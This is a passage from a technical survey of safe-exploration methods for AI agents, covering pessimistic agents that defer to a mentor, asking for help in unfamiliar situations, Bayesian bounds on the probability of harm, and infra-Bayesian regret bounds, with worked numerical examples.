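For example, if Y is 0.5 and X is 0.9, the agent defers when Z is below 0.4, which happens 20 per cent of the time.

Suppose m1, m2 and m3 have probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 in the altered game. At β = 0.4 the agent keeps only m1 and plays B, which is ruinous if m2 is true. At β = 0.85 it keeps m1 and m3, and avoids starting with B only because a small loss under m3 means that B guarantees just 49 on the first objective. It still ignores m2, which it takes into account only when β is at least 0.9.

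Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the value of the agent's policy eventually at least matches the mentor's and the probability of deferring tends to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. For example, if heads gives a reward of 1, tails gives 1/2 and the mentor tosses a fair coin, the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time, however high β is.

The safety result concerns events that have never happened. Let E be such an event, and let μ be the true environment. Consider a model μ_E that is identical to μ until E happens and gives zero reward from then on. No evidence can separate the two before E happens, so μ_E keeps a fixed share of μ's probability. If β is high enough, μ_E stays among the models the agent considers, and causing E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then chooses something else, or defers if every action has a worst-case value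 of zero. The probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time is at most

(1 − β) / (initial probability of μ_E).

Nobody has to describe E to the agent in advance, as long as recognising E is not too complex for the models on its list.

This argument is close to the proof of the destruction theorem. Both use a copy of the true environment in which something untried has an extreme consequence. In the destruction theorem's proof, the consequence is extremely good, and an agent that must do well in such copies tries everything. Here it is disastrous, and an agent that guards against such copies tries nothing new on its own.

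This protection requires a very high β. If μ_E starts with a probability of 0.001, keeping the risk below 5 per cent takes a β of 0.99995. Letting the mentor make all the decisions at first can raise the probabilities of μ and μ_E, which lowers the β required. A higher β also keeps more models, which can lower Y but never raise it, so with the same beliefs the agent defers to the mentor more often. The agent also avoids beneficial unprecedented events as readily as harmful ones.

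Cohen and Hutter assume that the true environment and the mentor's policy are on the lists and that the true reward never falls below some positive amount. Their performance guarantees hold only in the limit, because traps rule out regret bounds in general environments. The agent also requires far too much computation unless the list of models is very simple.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

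In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), an agent sees an input in each round and either acts or asks a mentor what to do. The payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding it in every round. The agent does not use a list of world models. It never observes these probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers.

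They assume *local generalisation*: using the mentor's answer for one input on another lowers the payoff by at most L times the distance between the two inputs. Even then, if the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the worst-case regret tends to 1, which means the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided.

The proof divides the inputs into many sections, with a different safe action in each. Suppose L is 1 and inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a range split into 10,000 sections. The wrong action then has at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and a 1 in 40,000 chance on average. An agent that asks 1,000 questions in a million rounds leaves at least 9,000 sections unexplored. If it guesses wrongly half the time in those sections, its chance of avoiding catastrophe over all the rounds is about 0.001 per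 cent.

An algorithm can succeed if the mentor's policy comes from a known class that would be simple enough to learn if mistakes were harmless. The algorithm weights each candidate policy by how well it has matched the mentor's answers, and usually follows a policy drawn according to these weights. It occasionally queries the mentor at random, and always does so when the current input is far from every input for which the mentor recommended the proposed action. The weights limit the number of mistakes, and the queries about unfamiliar inputs limit the harm from each one.

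With two actions and inputs described by n numbers, regret falls roughly like T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the number of times the agent asks for help grows roughly like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). Ignoring constants and logarithms, a million rounds with n = 1 give a regret of 0.01 and 100,000 requests for help. With n = 10, the regret is 0.52 and the agent asks for help in about 72 per cent of rounds. The guarantee is therefore of little practical use unless a few numbers are enough to judge whether two situations are similar.

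In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues extend the method to Markov decision processes with traps and infinitely many states, where the agent also has to earn reward. They compare the agent's total reward with the mentor's when both start from the same state, so an agent in Hell no longer counts as a success. Regret and the number of questions both grow more slowly than T. The exponent of T for regret is (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), which approaches 1 as the number of dimensions n grows, so high-dimensional problems are still difficult.

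Both papers measure the agent against the mentor, so the guarantee offers little protection if the mentor is careless. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if no reliably safe mentor exists. Plaut and colleagues describe a 2019 result in which Vanessa Kosoy showed that an agent can reach optimal performance with a mediocre mentor, as long as the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. That result requires a finite number of states and hypotheses.

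### Bounding the probability of harm

A system can also check each proposed action and block the dangerous ones. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) estimates the risk of an action from a hypothesis that is cautious but still plausible. If observations are independent draws from one distribution, the method uses the hypothesis with the highest product of current probability and predicted harm. A theorem in the paper shows that, after enough data, this hypothesis's harm estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm, but it does not specify how much data is enough.

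When observations depend on earlier ones, they use a set of hypotheses. A hypothesis belongs to the set if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the more probable ones. The risk estimate is the highest harm probability in the set. For example:

| Hypothesis | Current probability | Predicted harm |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| h2 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| h3 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
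| h4 | 0.02 | 0.90 |

At α = 0.1 the set contains h1 and h2, and the estimated risk is 0.02. Lowering α to 0.05 adds h3 and raises the estimate to 0.30, and lowering it to 0.01 raises the estimate to 0.90. The average risk over all four hypotheses is about 0.05. If α is below δ times the initial probability of the true hypothesis, then with probability at least 1 − δ the set always contains the true hypothesis, so the estimate is never too low.

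Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a simulated bandit with ten actions and ten unknown yes-or-no parameters. The bandit explodes if a reward exceeds a threshold, so pursuing reward is dangerous. With α close to 0, the method rejected almost every action, and the agent rarely died but earned little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and the agent often died. Intermediate values did about as well as averaging the harm over all hypotheses.

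With 1,024 equally likely settings of the parameters, a guarantee that holds with 95 per cent probability requires an α below about 0.00005. Risk also accumulates over a long run, even if the estimate for each action is correct. An agent that takes a 10 per cent risk of an explosion at every step has a 93 per cent chance of causing one within 25 steps.

### When the true model is not on the list

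The guarantees from Cohen and Hutter, and those from Bengio and colleagues, hold only if the true model has a positive probability from the start. This is hard to ensure for an agent in the physical world, because an exact model would have to describe people, other machines and the agent itself. If the true model is not among the candidates, the probabilities may settle on the model that best predicts ordinary observations, which may be badly wrong about a rare disaster.

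Kosoy and Alexander Appel began to develop *infra-Bayesianism* in 2020 to deal with this problem. In this framework, a hypothesis can describe only part of the environment and represent the rest with a set of probability distributions. The agent evaluates each option under the distribution in the set that is worst for that option, as in maximin expected utility.

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a robot that tidies or cooks in a home. Fixed probabilities describe the objects fairly well, but not the people. Suppose that under one hypothesis, the hall route has a success rate of 0.6 to 0.9 and the kitchen route 0.5 to 0.8, depending on what people do. The robot can guarantee a success rate of at least 0.6 by taking the hall, and its regret under this hypothesis is the shortfall from 0.6. The hypothesis is true as long as the rates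 stay within these ranges, even if people change their habits daily or react to the robot.

Several hypotheses can be true at once. If people also keep out of the kitchen, a second hypothesis might give that route a success rate of at least 75 per cent. A robot with low regret under both hypotheses must then succeed at about that rate or higher. Its guarantee is the strongest one given by any true hypothesis, and each hypothesis guarantees only what holds under every distribution in its set.

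Appel and Kosoy prove a regret bound of about H√(S³AT), ignoring logarithmic factors, for T episodes of H steps with S states and A actions. Their algorithm is not computationally efficient. The bound also does not address traps that last beyond an episode. If one mistake can reduce all later rewards to zero, every true hypothesis must allow zero reward for every action, so its worst-case value is zero and any policy satisfies the guarantee.

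Infra-Bayesian updating also solves the problem of the agent that would pay to avoid a free report because hearing "match" would make it give up a bet worth 5 for a sure 4.5. Aryal, Azam and colleagues (2026) explain in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* that the infra-Bayesian rule adds the value of the branches that did not occur to each distribution's score, as a fixed amount. If the plan was to bet after either report and m1 has probability p, this amount is 5(1 − p). Keeping the bet after "match" contributes 5p, for a total of 5 whatever p is. Switching to the sure amount contributes 2.25, and the total can be as low as 4.25, when p is 0.6, so the agent keeps the bet.

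Aryal and colleagues built a small infra-Bayesian agent and tested it on a bandit with two arms, which pay 1 with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7. In a risky world, the better arm sometimes costs 1,000. The agent has ordinary probabilities for which arm is better, but none for whether the world is risky. They compared it with Bayesian agents that do have a probability for this:

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
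|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did much better than a Bayesian agent with badly wrong expectations, but no better than one with correct expectations. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret equaled that of choosing the worse arm 99 times. The test doesn't show how the agent performs when its hypotheses leave out the true world, because they included both the safe and the risky world.

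### When every action might be fatal

Worst-case choice gives little guidance if the plausible set includes a disaster for every action. Suppose the agent adds a model under which all four actions give nothing in any round. Every action then has a worst value of 0, so maximin can't distinguish between them. Regret still can, because no action could have done better under the new model. But if the agent adds a separate model for each action, under which only that action is ruinous, regret can't distinguish between them well either.

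One safeguard is a default action, such as switching off. Bengio and colleagues end the episode when their method rejects every action. Stopping works as a default only if it is safe under every plausible model. A surgical robot that stops halfway through an operation may do more harm than one that continues.

An agent that can defer to a mentor does not need a default action that is safe in every situation. It can also learn from what the mentor does. If the mentor tries something new and no disaster follows, the agent can discard the models that predicted one without taking the risk on its own initiative. Bengio and colleagues suggest a mentor as a possible way to limit excessive caution. Cohen and colleagues point out that demonstrations may protect against more than a veto does, because a person might never carry out a dangerous, complicated sequence of actions but still fail to recognise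 it when an agent begins it. But the mentor has to be available when the agent asks, and asking does not help if the danger develops faster than a person can respond.

The remaining option is to narrow the set of models by lowering β or raising α. This lets the agent act alone, but both methods remove improbable models regardless of how much harm they predict. The agent removed m2 this way at β = 0.85.
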